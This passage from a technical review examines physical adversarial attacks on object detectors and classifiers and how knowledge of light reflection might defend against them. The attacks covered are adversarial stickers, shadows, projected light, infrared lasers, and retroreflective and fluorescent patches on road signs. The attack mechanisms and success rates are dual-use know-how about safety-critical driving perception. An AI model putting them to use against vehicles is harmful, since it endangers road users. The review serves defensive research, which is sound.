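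If the cylinder is varnished, a highlight might add 0.30 along its middle, which raises the bare surface there from 0.60 to 0.90. A matte sticker on top of the varnish stays at 0.20 and leaves a gap in the highlight. The ratio of sticker to bare surface is then 0.22 in the middle but still 0.33 at the sides, where there is no highlight. On a sticker laminated with a similar varnish, the highlight would continue without a break, at 0.50. A gap in a highlight therefore points to a change of material, but not necessarily to an adversarial sticker, since a matte company logo on a glossy van leaves the same gap.

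The reflection law can therefore reveal a patch whose shading or gloss is wrong for the surface it seems to lie on, but it cannot by itself reveal a well-attached sticker. It could also help a detector indirectly, because a sticker leaves the surface normals of a car door unchanged. A detector that relied more on shape and less on surface pattern would still have some correct evidence under the sticker.

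### Does shading weaken the pattern?

A sticker is shaded like any other surface, but experiments with an image classifier suggest that smooth changes in brightness do little to weaken its adversarial pattern. Shao (2023), in *Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack Patch*, pasted a patch into 1,000 photographs, and the classifier assigned the attacker's chosen class to 89.4% of them. Adding the same amount to every pixel of the patch left the rate almost unchanged, at 90.8%, while a slight blur cut it to 47.8%. Shao concludes that the patch's effect depends mostly on its local texture. Shading varies slowly across a smooth surface, so neighbouring inks keep their relative brightness and the texture survives. This evidence is indirect because shading multiplies brightness, whereas Shao's test added to it.

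Losing contrast harms the attack more. Shao also trained patches limited to about a quarter of the normal brightness range. These succeeded in 74.2% of photographs, but random colour errors of up to 20%, which a printer might introduce, reduced that to 27.3%. With the same errors, the full-range patch succeeded in 83.3%.

In photographs of 30 types of printed patch at five light levels, *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that attacks weakened as the light increased. A stronger lamp should not change the ratio of the sticker's brightness to the surface's, but the camera can change the ratio it records, which may explain the result. If the lamp on the cylinder doubles in strength and the exposure stays fixed, the middle of the bare surface should reach 1.20, but the camera records nothing above 1.00. The sticker reaches 0.40, so the recorded ratio rises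 from 0.33 to 0.40. The same limit removes differences between bright inks within a pattern.

### Flat signs

A road sign has almost no shading because its surface normals all point the same way, which makes $\cos\theta$ constant across the sign. On a flat panel with a brightness of 0.60, a digital patch with a constant brightness of 0.20 has a patch-to-panel brightness ratio of 0.33 everywhere, just as a real sticker would.

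Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, made use of this simplicity. They built a benchmark from 14,651 road signs in street photographs and adjusted each digital patch $P$ to the light on its sign:

$$P_{\text{relit}} = \alpha P + \beta$$

The multiplier $\alpha$ represents the combined effect of the lamp and the angle. The offset $\beta$ can account for light added across the whole sign, such as haze or an even sheen. The researchers estimated both from the dark and light tones of the real sign. To test this, they photographed 11 real signs in four scenes, with and without a printed patch, and compared the printed patch with the simulated one. The typical error was about 11% of the brightness range.

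Leaving out this small correction greatly increased the measured strength of the attack. When Hingun and colleagues did so, the attack's success rate rose by 23 percentage points against YOLOF, a single-stage detector, and by 14 against Faster R-CNN. Many signs in real photographs are dim, and a patch pasted at full brightness stands out from them more than a print would. Leaving out the correction for viewing angle mattered less. With the brightness correction in place, a patch 10 inches square raised the share of signs that Faster R-CNN missed from 4.3% to 15.4%. On flat objects, reflection therefore helps simulate stickers realistically but offers little help in spotting them.

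Shadows are a partial exception. When the edge of a tree's shadow crosses a sign, the shadow darkens both the sign and any real sticker it covers, while a carelessly pasted digital patch would stay bright. This cue is available only when a shadow falls across the sign, and it cannot distinguish a real sticker from the sign's own paint.

A sign detector also cannot ignore surface pattern, because it needs the pattern to read a speed limit, for example. Hingun and colleagues' main benchmark has 100 classes of sign, but grouping the signs by shape and size alone leaves only 11.

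### Printed relief and ordinary decals

Flat print can also imitate shading. A flat board facing the lamp reproduces the image of the cylinder exactly if its ink has albedos of 0.60, 0.52 and 0.30 from the middle outwards. An attacker could therefore print false relief to mislead a detector that relies on shape.

Moving the lamp distinguishes the real cylinder from the printed board. When the lamp shines from 60° to the right, the cylinder brightens to 0.60 on that side, falls to 0.30 in the middle and goes dark 60° round to the left. The whole board dims to half its former brightness, so its two sides still match. A single photograph shows only one lamp position, so a system would need a second light, a second viewpoint or outside knowledge of the shape to tell them apart.

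Legitimate decals are physically the same as adversarial stickers. A bus advertisement, a racing number and a parking permit all change the albedo and leave the shape alone, so a check that treated every such change as hostile would often raise false alarms. Looking for odd patterns instead can also produce false alarms. In the physical tests of *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, a defence called PAD found and removed the printed patches but often mistook people for patches.

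Attackers can also make their patterns look ordinary. Researchers at Waseda University and the Politecnico di Milano generated patches that resemble street graffiti and report attack success rates of up to 72.8% against traffic-sign recognition. A casual observer can't tell such a patch from common vandalism, nor can a detector tell them apart using the physics of reflection.

### Attacks that change only the light

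An attacker can also change the lighting without touching the surface. Most tests of this approach used image classifiers, which label an image without having to locate the objects in it. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) notes that earlier work focused on applications such as traffic signs and on convolutional networks, an older design. The success rates below are therefore weak evidence about current object detectors.

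If an object blocks two-thirds of the lamp's light over part of the cylinder, the brightness in its shadow falls to 0.20, 0.17 and 0.10, the same as for the dark sticker, so the two look identical in grey. Colour helps a little to distinguish them. *Shadows can be Dangerous* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2022) analysed 400 photographs and found that shaded areas had on average 43% of the lightness of lit ones, while the two colour channels stayed at 99% and 90% of their lit values. A coloured sticker would usually change those channels more.

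Zhong and colleagues searched for the triangular shadow that would most confuse a sign classifier, using only the classifier's outputs. Simulated shadows fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the signs in two standard datasets. Real shadows misled it more than 95% of the time as a camera moved towards the sign. A reflection prior might help, since a network that correctly attributed the dark triangle to lighting could ignore it.

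Projectors work the other way, because they can only add light. With a second light of strength $P$ from direction $\mathbf{p}$, a matte surface has the brightness

$$I = \rho\,\big[L\max(0,\mathbf{n}\cdot\mathbf{s}) + P\max(0,\mathbf{n}\cdot\mathbf{p})\big]$$

If a projector half as strong as the lamp shines on the cylinder from 60° to the right, the brightness on that side becomes 0.75 in the middle, 0.78 at 30° and 0.60 at 60°, which is 1.25, 1.5 and 2 times its former value. A sticker would need an albedo of 1.2 to look like that at 60°, but albedo can't exceed 1, so the law can rule out a sticker on a curved object of known albedo. On a flat sign, a distant projector multiplies the brightness by the same factor everywhere within a uniform spot, so there is no such variation to help distinguish it from a sticker.

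The same formula explains why these attacks depend so much on their surroundings. In bright sun $L$ is far larger than $P$, so the projection barely shows. The surface's albedo also limits which projected colours show up. In *Optical Adversarial Attack*, Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan (2021) had to measure how the projector and the scene responded to colour before their projected patterns would work. *CAPAA* (2025) reports that patterns designed for one network often fail on another, and it seeks patterns that mislead several classifiers from several camera positions. *VIPA* (2026) also includes the camera's position in its definition of the attack, and uses the same scene under plain grey light from the projector as its reference.

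Attacks that use mirrors avoid the problem of daylight because their light comes from the sun. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RFLA*, reflected sunlight through coloured plastic and a paper cut-out onto printed pictures two metres from the camera. The classifiers misread about four in five of the 48 photographs, and slightly more when a flashlight replaced the sun. The targets were flat prints of six images rather than real objects, and the test did not include detectors. The researchers expect the attack to fail in fog and rain.

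Some cars use cameras without infrared filters because they work better in the dark, but these cameras also record infrared light that people can't see. In *Invisible Reflections*, Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2024) reflected an infrared laser off real road signs, and the cameras recorded a purple or orange spot that a driver would not see. The optimised attack always succeeded in the main indoor tests. Outdoors, with the camera in a car moving at up to 13 km/h, it caused errors in at least 80% of frames. These driving tests mainly used classifiers that receive an already cropped sign.

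Sato and colleagues also tested complete detectors indoors. Faster R-CNN failed on stop signs at every distance, but YOLOv3 failed only at the distance they had designed the attack for. They suggest that using features from the whole image may protect YOLO. The attack is unlikely to work in strong sunshine without a more dangerous laser. Laser light leaves a grainy speckle on rough surfaces, which a later check could try to detect.

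### Stickers with unusual optics

Some attacks combine a surface with a particular light. *SwitchPatch* (2025) describes a printed patch whose effect changes when someone shines a coloured light on it. Under a red lamp only each ink's red albedo matters, and under a green lamp only its green albedo, so a single print can hold two patterns. Each ink still obeys Lambert's law in each colour. The patch worked better at night than by day, and its success rate was close to zero in strong sunlight.

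Retroreflective material sends light back towards its source. In *Adversarial Retroreflective Patches*, Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues (2024) proposed patches that shine in a car's headlights at night, and reported high success in early digital simulations. The same group developed the attack further in *Trapped by Their Own Light* (2025). The pattern looks bright to a camera near the headlights but much fainter to someone standing to the side. The BRDF can describe this behaviour, but a check that assumes a constant albedo cannot. Excess brightness alone would be weak evidence of an attack, because road signs also use retroreflective sheeting.

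The BRDF does not describe fluorescence. *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024) proposes painting a sign with fluorescent ink that stays invisible until an attacker shines ultraviolet light on it. The ink absorbs the ultraviolet and emits visible light, which adds to the light the sign reflects. If the ordinary lamp dims and the ultraviolet lamp does not, the painted area grows brighter relative to its surroundings, so its apparent albedo rises. The relative brightness of a real sticker under a single lamp would stay fixed.

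## Using reflection knowledge in training

Developers can build knowledge of reflection into a detector during training, through its layers, the loss or the training images. Most researchers who have tried this wanted networks that keep working at night, so most results concern changes in lighting. The main tests against attacks come from work on a 2026 method for heat-sensing cameras, and that method uses a different physical law.

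### A first layer that cancels the light

Lengyel, Garg and colleagues (2021) wanted a network that learns only from daytime images but still works at night. In *Zero-Shot Day-Night Domain Adaptation with a Physics Prior*, they designed a layer called CIConv (Color Invariant Convolution), which converts the photograph into a map of edges that stays nearly the same when the light dims. The rest of the network takes this map as its input.

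The layer starts from a version of the Kubelka–Munk model:

$$E(\lambda, x) = e(\lambda, x)\left[(1-\rho_f(x))^2 R_\infty(\lambda, x) + \rho_f(x)\right]$$

Here $E$ is the light of wavelength $\lambda$ that reaches the camera from point $x$, and $e$ is the light the lamp supplies at that wavelength. $R_\infty$ is the albedo of the material, and $\rho_f$ is the fraction of light that bounces straight off the surface, as from a mirror. On a matte surface $\rho_f$ is zero, so $E$ is $e$ times $R_\infty$. The aim is to compute a quantity from $E$ that depends on the material but not on the lamp.

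An exact calculation would need the whole spectrum, but a camera records only red, green and blue. CIConv therefore estimates the spectrum's overall brightness $E$, its slope $E_\lambda$ and its curvature $E_{\lambda\lambda}$ from those three values:

$$\begin{bmatrix} E \\ E_\lambda \\ E_{\lambda\lambda} \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 0.06 & 0.63 & 0.27 \\ 0.30 & 0.04 & -0.35 \\ 0.34 & -0.60 & 0.17 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} R \\ G \\ B \end{bmatrix}$$

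The slope compares red with blue, and the curvature compares green with the two ends of the spectrum.

Next, the layer blurs the image slightly, measures how each of the three quantities changes across it, and divides each change by the local brightness. For brightness itself, the horizontal result is

$$W_x = \frac{E_x}{E}$$

where $E_x$ is the horizontal change in $E$. If the lamp dims by half, $E_x$ and $E$ both halve and $W_x$ stays the same. At the edge of the dark sticker on the grey cylinder, for example, the brightness drops from 0.60 to 0.20. The change is 0.40, and the blurred brightness at the edge is also 0.40, so the relative change is 1.0. With half the light, the brightness drops from 0.30 to 0.10, and the relative change is 0.20 divided by 0.20, which is again 1.0. The layer combines the three horizontal and three vertical results into a single edge strength:

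$$W = \frac{1}{E}\sqrt{\sum_{d \in \{x,\,y\}} \left(E_d^2 + E_{\lambda d}^2 + E_{\lambda\lambda d}^2\right)}$$

where $d$ stands for the horizontal direction $x$ or the vertical direction $y$.

Increasing the width of the blur, $\sigma$, removes more noise but also more fine detail. CIConv learns the width during training by adjusting a number $s$, with $\sigma = 2^s$. In Lengyel and colleagues' tests, the learned value matched the best fixed value for daytime images and was also the best for night images, which the network had not been trained on.

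Finally, the layer takes the logarithm of $W^2$, subtracts the average over the image and divides by the standard deviation. The resulting single channel replaces red, green and blue as the input to the rest of the network.

$W$ cancels the intensity of the light but not its colour, and it still contains edges caused by shading. Lengyel and colleagues also tried versions that cancel more. One, $C$, measures changes in the ratio $E_\lambda / E$, which shading doesn't affect because it multiplies $E_\lambda$ and $E$ by the same factor. Another also cancels the colour of the lamp, and a third cancels highlights. These versions miss edges between greyish colours and tend to amplify noise in dark areas, and $W$ did best overall.

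The researchers tested the CIConv layer in ResNet-18, an image classifier, using 10,000 daytime training photographs of ten classes of everyday objects. When training included ordinary augmentation (random changes to the images' brightness, contrast, hue and saturation), adding CIConv raised night accuracy from 48.3% to 59.7% and daytime accuracy slightly, from 80.4% to 81.5%. Without augmentation, CIConv raised night accuracy from 36.0% to 53.6%. CIConv alone therefore improved night accuracy more than augmentation alone did.

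On street scenes, where a segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel, the average overlap between predicted and true regions rose from 34.1% to 41.6% on one set of night images and from 30.6% to 34.5% on another. Methods that also used night images in training reached up to 49.4% and 42.5%, respectively. These results are five years old, and none comes from an object detector. They cover changes in lighting, but not occlusion, digital attacks or real stickers.

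### Why cancelling the light does not cancel a sticker

A matte sticker changes the albedo of a surface, and CIConv is designed to preserve changes in albedo. In the cylinder example, the edge of the sticker has the same strength in bright and dim light. An adversarial pattern would pass through the layer in the same way. The layer might even help an attacker, because a pattern that works in one light would reach the network nearly unchanged in another, though Lengyel and colleagues did not test this.

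The versions that cancel shading also keep the attacker's pattern while discarding evidence of shape, which a thin sticker leaves intact. None of the versions helps directly with occlusion, because no ratio can recover light from a hidden surface.

CIConv also discards colour that a detector may need. Lengyel and colleagues found that simply adding the edge map to the original red, green and blue channels made the results worse. They also note that the layer assumes matte, opaque materials and a single uniform light, and that processing inside a camera distorts the brightness values the physics relies on.

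Training can be harder with such inputs. *Addressing Illumination-Based Domain Shifts in Deep Learning*, a study from Delft University of Technology, trained segmentation networks on colour invariants computed from images. These networks settled in worse local minima than networks trained on ordinary colour images. A local minimum is a set of network weights that no small adjustment can improve, even though a better set exists elsewhere. Transferring knowledge from a network trained on ordinary images raised their results to match or exceed that network's.

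The Delft study traced another part of the problem to batch normalisation, a common step that rescales a network's internal signals. Networks that used it performed poorly when the lighting changed. Instance normalisation, which rescales each image separately, was a simple remedy. Combining these measures improved night-time segmentation by 14.5% without extra training data, so the figure does not measure the benefit of colour invariants alone. The study tested changes in lighting, not occlusion or attacks.

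### Detectors that use colour ratios

YOLA is a later method that applies the same idea to object detectors. Hong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *You Only Look Around*, begin with Lambert's law for neighbouring pixels $p_1$ and $p_2$ and form the cross-colour ratio

$$M_{rb} = \frac{R_{p_1} B_{p_2}}{R_{p_2} B_{p_1}}$$

At each pixel, shading multiplies red and blue by the same factor, so it cancels in the ratio of red to blue. The lamp's colour is nearly the same at neighbouring pixels, so it cancels when one pixel's ratio is divided by its neighbour's. The result depends only on the albedos.

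Suppose one pixel lies on red paint, with an albedo of 0.6 for red light and 0.1 for blue, and its neighbour lies on a grey sticker, with an albedo of 0.2 for both. The lamp has an intensity of 1.0 in red and 0.8 in blue, and its light hits both pixels at 60° from the surface normal, which halves the light they receive. The paint pixel then has values of 0.30 in red and 0.04 in blue, and the sticker pixel has 0.10 and 0.08. The ratio is (0.30 × 0.08) / (0.10 × 0.04) = 6. The albedos alone give the same result, (0.6 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.1) = 6. Two pixels on the same paint give a ratio of 1, even if the surface bends between them.

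A grey sticker on the grey cylinder also gives a ratio of 1, because neither surface has a colour of its own. The ratio therefore does not show the sticker. It would also hide a black-and-white adversarial pattern on a grey car, but not a colourful one. However, YOLA combines the ratios with the original image before passing them to the detector, so the detector still receives every pattern.

YOLA does not use the ratio in its fixed form. It works with logarithms, which turn the ratio into a sum, and learns a set of small filters $\mathcal{W}$ that slide over the image:

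$$f_{rb} = \mathcal{W} * \log R - \mathcal{W} * \log B, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 0$$

The star stands for the sliding operation, and the $w_i$ are the weights of a filter. The lamp adds nearly the same amount to every logarithm in a small neighbourhood, so weights that sum to zero remove its contribution. The software enforces this by subtracting each filter's average weight from its weights. Within that limit, training adjusts the filters to improve detection.

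Hong and colleagues tested YOLA on ExDark, a set of 7,363 low-light photographs with 12 object classes, and on DARK FACE, a set of faces photographed at night. They also removed parts of the method in turn, using the TOOD detector. The scores are mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

| Version | ExDark | DARK FACE |
|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 72.5 | 62.1 |
| With fixed colour ratios | 73.8 | 64.5 |
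| With learned filters, weights free | 74.7 | 66.9 |
| With learned filters, weights summing to zero | 75.2 | 67.4 |

The fixed ratios, which come from the physics, raised the score on ExDark by 1.3 points. Learned filters did better, but the requirement that cancels the lamp's effect added only the last half point on each dataset. The filters with free weights still contain some of the physics, because they subtract one colour from another, which cancels shading. With the older detector YOLOv3, the whole method raised the ExDark score from 71.0 to 72.7.

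Three methods that brighten images for human viewers lowered YOLOv3's score on ExDark to between 68.5 and 69.4. On well-lit photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, YOLA raised TOOD's stricter mAP score from 41.7 to 42.3, so the module did not hurt detection in good light. All these detectors were trained on images like those in the test, which makes the task easier than CIConv's day-to-night tests.

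Lambert's law ignores highlights, and night scenes are full of them. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FRBNet*, therefore write the brightness in each colour as $D(1 + H)$, where $D$ is the diffuse part and $H$ is the strength of the highlight relative to it. The logarithm of the red-to-green ratio then contains an unwanted remainder,

$$\log(1 + H_R) - \log(1 + H_G)$$

On grey paint under a white lamp, $H_R$ and $H_G$ are equal and the remainder is zero. On red paint, the same white highlight adds proportionally much more to the weak green light than to the strong red light, so the remainder is not zero. FRBNet uses a Fourier transform to separate the logarithms of the colours into coarse and fine patterns. A learned filter then suppresses the coarsest patterns, which come mostly from the lighting, and patterns in particular directions. The derivation assumes that the highlight is weaker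 than the diffuse light, which would not hold if a headlamp shone into the camera.

With YOLOv3 on ExDark, FRBNet scored 74.9, compared with 72.7 for YOLA. With TOOD, the scores were nearly equal, at 75.4 for FRBNet and 75.2 for YOLA. *AMIEOD* (2026), a detector that combines several image-enhancement networks, also reports better results than YOLA in the dark. *ILLRAW* (2026) runs detection on the raw values from the camera's sensor, in line with Lengyel and colleagues' criticism of processed photographs. It uses the differences in light intensity between colour channels and between parts of the image. All four detectors address lighting, and their published tests do not cover occlusion or adversarial patches.

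### Teaching a network to predict albedo and shading

Developers can also add a loss term that trains a network to separate albedo from shading while it learns to detect objects. The network's early layers feed both the detector and a small decoder that estimates the image's albedo and shading. The decoder can estimate them well only if these shared layers retain information that distinguishes a surface from the light on it, and the detector can use the same information. Developers can remove the decoder after training, so the finished detector runs as fast as one trained without it.

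In general form, the combined loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{det}} + a\,\lVert I - A \odot S\rVert^2 + b\,\lVert A - \hat{A}\rVert^2 + c\,\lVert A_{\text{bright}} - A_{\text{dark}}\rVert^2$$

where $I$ is the image, $A$ and $S$ are the predicted albedo and shading, $\hat{A}$ is a target albedo, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ set the weight of each term. Shading here includes the strength of the lamp. The detection loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{det}}$ rewards correct boxes and classes. The term with weight $a$ rewards albedo and shading that multiply back to the original image, the term with weight $b$ rewards an albedo close to the target, and the term with weight $c$ rewards the same albedo for a bright and a dark picture of the same scene.

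Many pairs of albedo and shading multiply to the same image, so checking their product against the image cannot by itself identify the correct pair. At the side of the grey cylinder, where the albedo is 0.6 and the shading 0.5, a network could copy the image's brightness of 0.30 into the albedo map and set the shading to 1.0. The target term penalises that answer by (0.3 − 0.6)² = 0.09. If the lamp dims by half, the copied albedo falls from 0.30 to 0.15, and comparing the albedos predicted under bright and dim light adds a penalty of (0.30 − 0.15)² = 0.0225. The correct albedo of 0.6 incurs neither penalty.

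In *Boosting Object Detection with Zero-Shot Day-Night Domain Adaptation*, Du, Shi and Deng (2023) trained a detector called DAI-Net along these lines. They use Retinex theory, an older account of vision that also treats an image as reflectance times illumination. Their decoder branches off after the second convolutional layer because separating reflectance from illumination is a task for the early stages of a network. To compare bright and dark images, they match the internal features that feed the decoder. *Learning Adversarial Augmentation Policies for Robust Garlic Seedling Detection* (2026) explains that DAI-Net creates the dark images by darkening ordinary photographs, imitating how a camera processes a dark scene.

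Learning the decomposition from scratch alongside detection was unstable and sometimes failed. Du and colleagues therefore used a separate network, already trained to decompose images, to supply the target reflectance and illumination. This made training more stable, but the targets are only that network's estimates. If it classifies a shadow as dark paint, the loss trains the detector's decoder to make the same error.

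Sun and colleagues compared several of these approaches on ExDark:

| Method | Where the knowledge enters | YOLOv3 | TOOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | Nowhere | 71.0 | 72.5 |
| DarkIR | Brightens the image first | 68.2 | 72.0 |
| YOLA | Colour ratios in the first layers | 72.7 | 75.2 |
| DAI-Net | Loss and synthetic dark images | 73.4 | Not reported |
| FRBNet | Colour ratios with a highlight term | 74.9 | 75.4 |

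The decomposition loss improved YOLOv3 by 2.4 points, slightly more than YOLA's ratios did. The gains from all these methods are small compared with the drops in performance that adversarial patches cause, and the comparison covers only low light.

The shading map is more promising than the albedo map for handling stickers. In a correct decomposition, the sticker on the cylinder appears in the albedo map, while the shading continues smoothly underneath it. The edge of a lorry in front of a car usually changes both maps. A detector that learned this difference could rely more on shading where the albedo looks suspicious. DAI-Net's current training emphasises the albedo map, which contains the sticker, because albedo stays constant from day to night.

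### Training on rendered images

Rendering lets developers control the physical causes of an image as well as its final colours. They start with a three-dimensional model of a car, set the albedo and gloss of its surface, and choose the lamps and the camera position. To add a sticker, they change the albedo of part of the surface, and the software calculates the sticker's shading and highlights along with the car's. To add occlusion, they place another object in front. The software can compute the car's exact outline from the model, including the hidden part, so no one has to label the images by hand.

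Ordinary augmentation can't produce all of these changes. It applies the same brightness, contrast, hue or saturation adjustment to every pixel, so two pixels with equal values stay equal. Moving a lamp can make them differ. The left and right sides of the cylinder match when the lamp is at the camera, but not when it shines from one side. *Learning Adversarial Augmentation Policies for Robust Garlic Seedling Detection* trains a policy to pick difficult augmentations for each image. This makes better use of the available adjustments, but a policy can't reproduce the effect of moving a lamp by choosing among adjustments that keep equal pixels equal.

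Training on rendered stickers also keeps a network from learning a misleading shortcut. If developers instead paste flat digital patches onto shaded objects, the network may learn to ignore regions with the wrong shading. It would then do well on similar patches in a test but fail on a real sticker, whose shading is correct. Hingun and colleagues also showed with their road-sign benchmark that patches pasted at full brightness are much stronger attacks than realistic ones, so training on them would prepare a network for unrealistic attacks.

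Varying the materials could shift a network's attention from surface pattern to shape. If the training images show the same car in hundreds of paints and decals, the pattern on the door no longer helps to predict the class, while the shape of the body still does. For a stronger test, developers can search for the sticker that does most damage to the current network and then train on it:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{object}}\Big[\max_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{light, view}}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{det}}\big(\theta,\ \text{render}(\text{object}, p, \text{light}, \text{view})\big)\Big]$$

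The inner search looks for a pattern $p$ that raises the detection loss on average over many lights and viewpoints. The outer search adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to lower that loss. This is a form of adversarial training, and it takes a lot of compute because every step of the search needs new renderings.

The evidence for this approach is much weaker than the argument for it. Lengyel and colleagues rendered ten classes of object under lamps of different strengths and colours, then trained classifiers under one standard light and tested them under the others. The ordinary classifier's accuracy fell quickly as the light moved away from the standard, while the CIConv networks were more stable. The experiment shows why varied light might be useful in training, but it did not measure the benefit or include any occluders or stickers.

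The darkened photographs used to train DAI-Net come closer, and they did help on real night images, but they were not made by rendering a three-dimensional scene. Hong and colleagues warn that relying heavily on synthetic images could limit a method in the real world. Sun and colleagues give the example of real night scenes, where streetlights, headlamps and neon signs light small areas unevenly, an effect that synthetic darkening does not reproduce well. Rendering could in principle include these lights, but it would require building more elaborate scenes.

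### Adversarial training with heat radiation

Better evidence that physical knowledge can help against attacks comes from thermal infrared cameras, which record the heat radiation that objects emit rather than the visible light they reflect. The thermal method doesn't use albedo or shading in visible light, so its results support a reflection prior at most indirectly.

*Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling* (Zhao, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) starts from Planck's law, which gives the radiation of an ideal emitter at each temperature. Real objects emit a fraction of that, depending on their material. An infrared camera shows stronger radiation as a lighter grey. The exact grey of a car or a person changes with the weather and the time of day, but one class often stays lighter than another. If people are usually lighter than lamp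 posts, for instance, a detector can learn to expect this.

The method, called KGAT, turns this regularity into a number for each training image. It averages the grey values inside the labelled boxes of each class, adds the background, and ranks them from dark to light. It then repeats the calculation with the boxes that the detector predicts. A badly placed box takes in some background, which alters its average and may alter the ranking. The Spearman rank correlation measures how well the two rankings agree:

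$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_k d_k^2}{K(K^2-1)}$$

where $K$ is the number of items and $d_k$ is the difference between the two ranks of item $k$. Here $\rho$ is a correlation, not an albedo. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. If an image contains a background and three classes, and the predicted boxes swap the top two places, the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

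The obvious next step would be to add $1 - \rho$ to the loss. Ranks change in jumps, however, so this quantity gives the training algorithm no slope to follow. KGAT uses the correlation to decide how much each image counts instead:

$$w^{\rho} = 1 - \log(\beta\rho + 1), \qquad \beta = 0.5$$

An image with a perfect ranking gets a weight of 0.59, and one with a completely reversed ranking gets 1.69. Training therefore gives more weight to images where the predictions contradict the thermal order.

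Some orders are more reliable than others. For each pair of classes, Zhao and colleagues count the images in which one is lighter and those in which the other is lighter, and divide the difference by the total. If people are lighter than cars in 90 of 100 images, the stability is (90 − 10)/100 = 0.8. If the split is even, the stability is zero. The average over the pairs in an image, $\mathcal{S}$, gives a further weight:

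$$w^{\mathcal{S}} = (0.95 + 0.1\,\mathcal{S})^{1.1}$$

This ranges only from about 0.95 to 1.06, so it makes a gentle correction. The complete loss over $N$ images is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KGAT}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i^{\rho}\, w_i^{\mathcal{S}}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{det}}^{i}$$

This loss uses adversarial images. Before each training step, the software changes every pixel by up to 8/255 of the brightness range to raise the detection loss as much as it can. These small changes cover the whole image, whereas a sticker covers a small area and can change its pixels by any amount.

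#### Results on M3FD and other datasets

The main dataset, M3FD, contains 4,200 images with six classes: people, cars, buses, motorcycles, trucks and lamps. Zhao and colleagues compared KGAT with ordinary training and seven existing defences, and also added KGAT to three of those defences. MTD is a standard form of adversarial training that attacks both the class and the position of a box. SALC combines adversarial training with changes to the network. CWAT weights classes differently without using physical knowledge. The scores below are YOLOv8's AP50, averaged over the classes.

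| Training method | No attack | Combined attack | Blur | Random noise | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 81.6 | 11.8 | 57.3 | 51.7 | 34.4 |
| MTD | 65.8 | 55.9 | 41.0 | 46.8 | 53.9 |
| MTD with KGAT | 72.2 | 68.8 | 47.4 | 55.9 | 63.8 |
| CWAT | 67.6 | 62.2 | 42.4 | 47.7 | 57.4 |
| SALC | 71.2 | 61.3 | 43.9 | 51.2 | 58.2 |
| SALC with KGAT | 73.9 | 69.9 | 52.4 | 60.7 | 66.5 |

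The combined attack changes pixels to disrupt both the predicted classes and the predicted boxes. It cut the ordinary detector's score from 81.6 to 11.8, while the best version with KGAT scored 69.9 under the same attack. However, that version scored 7.7 points lower than ordinary training on clean images and 4.9 points lower on blurred ones. The last column includes the score without an attack, so it does not measure robustness alone.

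KGAT also helped against DAG, a type of attack that was not used in training and that searches for damaging pixel changes in a different way. Adding KGAT to SALC raised the score under DAG from 60.1 to 71.2. The attackers had full access to the trained network, and the defence lies in its weights, so the attacks targeted the defended network. Most of the searches ran for only ten steps, though, and longer ones might do more damage.

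KGAT also helped with other detectors and datasets. On M3FD, adding it to SALC raised the nine-test average from 56.5 to 62.5 for Faster R-CNN and from 63.2 to 70.8 for DINO, a transformer-based detector. On KAIST, which shows mostly pedestrians, DINO's average rose from 63.2 to 69.3. Zhao and colleagues attribute the smaller gain on KAIST to the lack of other classes to rank.

For DINO on FLIR-ADAS, a driving dataset with 15 classes, the best version of KGAT beat the strongest competing method, SALC, by 4.8 points. SALC averaged 60.0. The KGAT paper describes a 9.0-point improvement over the second-best method, but its results show that this is the gain over MTD.

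#### How much the physics contributes

KGAT gives some images more weight in training, but it doesn't give the detector a thermal law to apply. Extra weight on difficult images might help however they are chosen. CWAT also adjusts weights and did less well, which is some evidence that the method of choosing matters. But the two methods differ in other respects, so a version of KGAT with a scrambled class order would be a cleaner control.

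A comparison across pairs of classes supports the physical explanation more directly. Zhao and colleagues grouped the M3FD images by the classes they contain and measured robustness for all 15 pairs. KGAT clearly improved robustness on images with a stable thermal order, but only slightly on those with an unstable order. This pattern would be less expected if KGAT helped only by giving extra attention to hard images.

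The researchers also give a proof that their weighting improves the ranking more than the plain detection loss does. They assume that a weighted training step improves detection most for classes that contrast strongly with the background. This assumption is close to the conclusion, so most of the support for the claim comes from the experiments.

KGAT adds about 4% to SALC's training time and nothing to the running time of the finished detector. It also tolerates inaccurate box labels. When the researchers shifted and resized the training boxes by up to 30%, SALC with KGAT scored 59.3 under the combined attack, and SALC alone scored 49.3.

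#### Patches and occlusion

The closest test to a sticker used adversarial infrared patches, which change how warm part of a person appears to the camera. Zhao and colleagues applied the patches to FLIR-ADAS pedestrian images that the detector had recognised with high confidence, so average precision was 100% before the attack. It fell to 25.6% for SALC and 35.6% for SALC with KGAT, and the attack succeeded in 71.4% and 65.6% of cases respectively. Adding physical knowledge made the attack less effective, but it still succeeded about two-thirds of the time. The attack was designed for physical use, but this test used dataset images, so it does not show what would happen with patches worn in front of a camera.

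Zhao and colleagues did not test occlusion separately. They expect the method to perform worse when a hot object covers a large part of the scene, because the object changes the grey values that the ranking depends on. Extreme air temperatures can also reverse the usual order between classes.

#### From heat to visible light

KGAT would need a different physical relation to work on ordinary photographs. In visible light, a car's average brightness depends mainly on its paint, so cars may be lighter than people in one image and darker in the next. The stability of that pair would be close to zero. A reflection prior needs a relation that holds for any paint, such as the way shading follows the curve of a door or the constant brightness ratio between a sticker and the surface beside it. These relations apply within an object, and a detector would need some estimate of the object's shape to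 use them.

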